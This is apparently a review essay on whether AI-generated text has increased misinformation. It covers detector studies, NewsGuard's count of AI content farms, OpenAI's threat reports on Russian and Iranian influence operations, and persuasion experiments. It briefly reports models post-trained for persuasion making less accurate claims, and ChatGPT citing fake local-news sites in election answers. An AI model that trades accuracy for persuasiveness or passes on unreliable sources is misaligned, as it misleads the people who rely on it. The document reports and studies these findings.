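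This is weak evidence that nothing changed. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* calculates that the workers checked only about 250 sites, seven or eight per month. With 33 monthly figures, a correlation would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate rise in falsehood. It also excluded claims too vague to refute. The researchers did find that machine-written sites resembled one another more closely in meaning and were about twice as likely to have a positive tone.

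Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them machine-written and another 4% mixed. Some of the researchers work at Pangram Labs, but false positives can't account for much of this result, because Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022. The same rate would produce fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flags in the newspaper sample.

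The researchers then checked 100 articles labeled "machine-written" and 100 labeled "human-written". They found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. With samples of 100, the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 524 of every 10,000 articles would be machine-written, and 215 of these would contain a false claim. About 9,085 would be human-written, and 454 of these would contain one. Machine-written articles would be about eight times as likely to contain a false claim but would account for only about a third of the articles with one, leaving aside the mixed articles.

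The machine-written articles were also concentrated in subjects that attract little propaganda. Pangram's average score, which runs from 0 to 100%, was 27.7% for weather reports and 4.3% for articles about war. Papers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. Opinion writing at large papers was an exception. In *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles, and guest writers such as politicians and executives accounted for much of the difference. Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles from different papers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

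### Counting unreliable news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, keeps the best-known count of what it calls AI content farms. Its first count found 49 sites in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, reports that the count had reached 3,006 sites in 16 languages by 17 March 2026. The Decoder puts the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month.

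To get on the list, a site must meet four conditions:

- a substantial part of its content comes from AI
- it publishes that content without much human oversight
- an average reader could take it for the work of journalists
- it does not clearly disclose the use of AI

A site doesn't have to publish anything false to be counted. Sadeghi and colleagues write that these sites are often the source of false claims about brands, public health and politicians, but the total of 3,006 doesn't show how many of them make such claims or how many people read the sites.

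The growth in NewsGuard's count partly reflects better searching. *The rise of AI-generated news websites* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) describes how NewsGuard's analysts began by looking for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. That search could catch an operator who carelessly left an error message in an article, but not a more careful one. NewsGuard (2026) has since combined Pangram's detector with its own analysts, which should catch sites that the old method missed. NewsGuard sells the resulting data, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but its count is much lower than the one reported in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), which is more than 15,000 in French alone. The two counts may be based on different definitions of such a site, but NewsGuard's number is best read as a minimum.

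Most of these sites appear to exist to make money. Automated advertising systems place ads on them regardless of quality, so an operator profits from any article that attracts clicks. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought failing news sites and filled them with AI content. The company halted publication after the investigation. The 2019 warnings focused on people who wanted to deceive and gave less attention to people who would publish anything cheap.

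### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI had its first real evidence about misuse after it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It had prepared for influence operations, with rules and monitoring focused on dangers such as misleading political content. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

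One of OpenAI's safeguards limited the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A trial with longer output showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater risk. Lowe had worried about the same thing in 2019, and so had the DeepMind researchers in 2021.

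The review didn't rule out influence operations, and it gave no figures for any type of misuse. It also covered a period when customers had to apply for access. A covert operator might have preferred to avoid applying, and ChatGPT later removed most of that obstacle.

### The threat reports

Since 2024 OpenAI has regularly published accounts of operations it has shut down. Its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, found that none of the networks had attracted much real engagement. By October 2024 the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI*. The prediction that malicious actors would adopt language models was therefore correct, but adoption came several years later than the alarm over GPT-2 might have suggested.

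Influence operators have mostly used AI models to speed up what they already did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes groups adding AI to their existing tools instead of building new operations around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that an operator may use several companies' models at different stages of the work, so each company may see only part of it. Google's threat analysts similarly reported in January 2025 that influence operators were using its Gemini models for research, translation and drafting.

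OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows how ordinary this work can be. People using accounts probably based in China invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to social media automatically, and used it to tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets and polish reports on their own work.

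These reports can't show how common such operations are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations as one of seven kinds of abuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable ones, not typical ones. A company also sees only what people do on its own service, so the developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with it after they download it.

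### Three operations from 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of this in its English output.

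They mainly used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, usually asking them to follow the institute. One operator used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine and the German government. Another used it to design logos for a dozen channels.

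ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A paper on migration policy carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers the institute listed as its own said the claim was false. Copying takes even less effort than generating text, and the stolen papers were real scholarship.

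The wording of some of the remaining material exposed its operators. One article called Germany's governing parties the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light that no German or English writer would choose. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Goldstein and colleagues had predicted that language models would help propagandists with foreign idiom, and these phrases show why that would be useful.

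OpenAI did not say how many posts the operation produced. A typical post received few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had larger followings, of 10,000 to 20,000 each, though follower counts don't show how many real people read a channel. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One, for material confined to a single community, to Six, for material that prompts a change in policy or a call for violence.

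Two operations that OpenAI exposed that October seem to have got further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest it has given an operation it disrupted.

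Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models for campaign material, although Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that they did create fake leaked documents. The operators ran a research centre through an invented person called Mia Clark. The local staff they recruited wrote much of what the centre published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

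The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles with news outlets under the names of invented journalists. A model could write far more than that in an afternoon, but each article had the audience of an established publication. Operators in these cases also boasted to their superiors that news outlets had repeated their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate, so their accounts are poor evidence of success.

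### Whether generated text misleads more people

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what happens when a real propaganda site adopts a language model. The researchers studied DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and began using an OpenAI model in September 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers also showed Americans articles from before and after the change, and the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

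A model therefore let the site produce more without losing quality, much as OpenAI had feared. But this was one site, and other things may have changed there at the same time. The persuasion test also relied on researchers to show people the articles, and reaching readers is the hard part for a propagandist. DCWeekly's best-known success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts, started as a video on an obscure YouTube channel and spread because prominent people, including some American politicians, repeated it.

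In an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and four other researchers tested claims from real covert propaganda campaigns on 8,221 Americans. About 24% agreed with a claim when they had read nothing about it, 47% after reading the original propaganda, and 44% after reading an article by GPT-3, an older model. If this result is typical, replacing human writers with a model saves money but doesn't make individual articles more persuasive.

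In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Post-training a model for persuasion raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting models to fill their answers with factual claims, and the methods that persuaded people most also tended to make those claims less accurate.

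Tailoring the argument to the individual mattered less. This counts against one of the oldest fears in the field, since Brundage and colleagues had imagined in 2018 that each voter in a swing district might get a different message. A model trained to persuade also became less truthful, although nobody had instructed it to lie, which supports another of those fears. However, the participants had agreed to take part, and most people don't discuss politics at length with a chatbot run by a stranger.

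### Supply, demand and distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that fears about generative AI were overblown. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce before language models, yet most people saw few of them. A small minority consumed most misinformation and sought it out because it suited their existing views. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, producing ten times as many false articles will mostly give that minority more to choose from.

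They also argued that better-written misinformation would make little difference, because existing producers could already write convincingly when they wanted to. Personalised messages would still have to reach the right person, and there was little evidence that targeting changes many minds. They added that honest publishers can use the same tools to improve their work.

Much of the later evidence fits this. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* reports that most machine-written articles do not appear in Google's results or in ChatGPT's answers. Graphite suggests that publishers stopped increasing their share of machine-written articles because such articles did badly in search. This is a guess at their motives, but if it is right, poor distribution limited supply. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of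 the misinformation on politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated around the major elections of 2024. Among OpenAI's Russian cases, the operation with the greatest reach relied heavily on unwitting employees.

O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, calls false AI content a fast-growing share of what fact-checkers investigate, and describes a study of 112 examples that people had seen tens of millions of times in total. The study included altered as well as wholly generated material, and its total does not separate text from pictures. NewsGuard's tracking page highlights false claims that include an edited photograph of a missile and a fake video of an iPhone charger. Forged pictures may be doing more damage than the articles that OpenAI worried about in 2019.

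The way content reaches readers can also change. In October 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT was drawing on a network of sites that imitated local newspapers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive races for Congress, roughly half of those tested. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published only 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

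Whether a person or a model wrote those stories hardly matters here, since anyone could write 16 by hand. The sites needed very few readers because a chatbot repeated their claims to people who had asked it sincere questions. Simon, Altay and Mercier assumed that false stories mostly reach people who want them. That assumption gets weaker if chatbots deliver such stories to everyone else.

### What the known cases may miss

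The most common reply to the sceptics is that successful operations go undetected. Some evidence supports this. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers revealed that they had run AI accounts for months on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, apparently without the forum's users realising they were AI. State-backed groups have more resources and no duty to disclose what they do. Still, undetected operations could be as ineffective as the detected ones, so their effect is uncertain and the missing evidence doesn't justify assuming the worst.

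The gap is wider outside English. NewsGuard's list covers 16 languages, and the much larger French count shows how much can exist even in a widely spoken one. In *The uneven rise*, the second detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of machine text in a test on languages other than English, so the researchers used it only on English pages. They found less machine text on non-English pages. Russell and colleagues found the opposite in American newspapers, where Pangram flagged 31% of articles in other languages and 8% of those in English. Most of the flagged non-English articles were in Spanish and may reflect the use of AI for translation. Neither study provides much evidence about small languages, and hardly anyone has looked for machine text in them.

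*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues, describes another worry, that one operator could soon run thousands of accounts that talk to people and to one another, adjusting their messages as they go. Such a network would create an appearance of agreement without copied text to expose it. The automated logins and invented personas in OpenAI's June 2026 report are early steps in that direction, though still a long way from a network that runs itself. Current models can already carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the lack of success up to 2026 is a poor guide to the next few years.

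Machine text could also do harm by making people doubt what is true. In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, about 75% of American adults leaned towards agreeing that they were running into more false information as AI content spread, even though the researchers' own fact-checks had found no such rise. If people come to discount everything they read, a politician can dismiss an accurate report as fake, which is known as the "liar's dividend". Dolezal and colleagues raise this possibility but did not measure it. They surveyed beliefs at only one point in time, so their results can't show whether trust has fallen or whether machine text caused the suspicion. Eight years of warnings about machine text may also have contributed to the suspicion.
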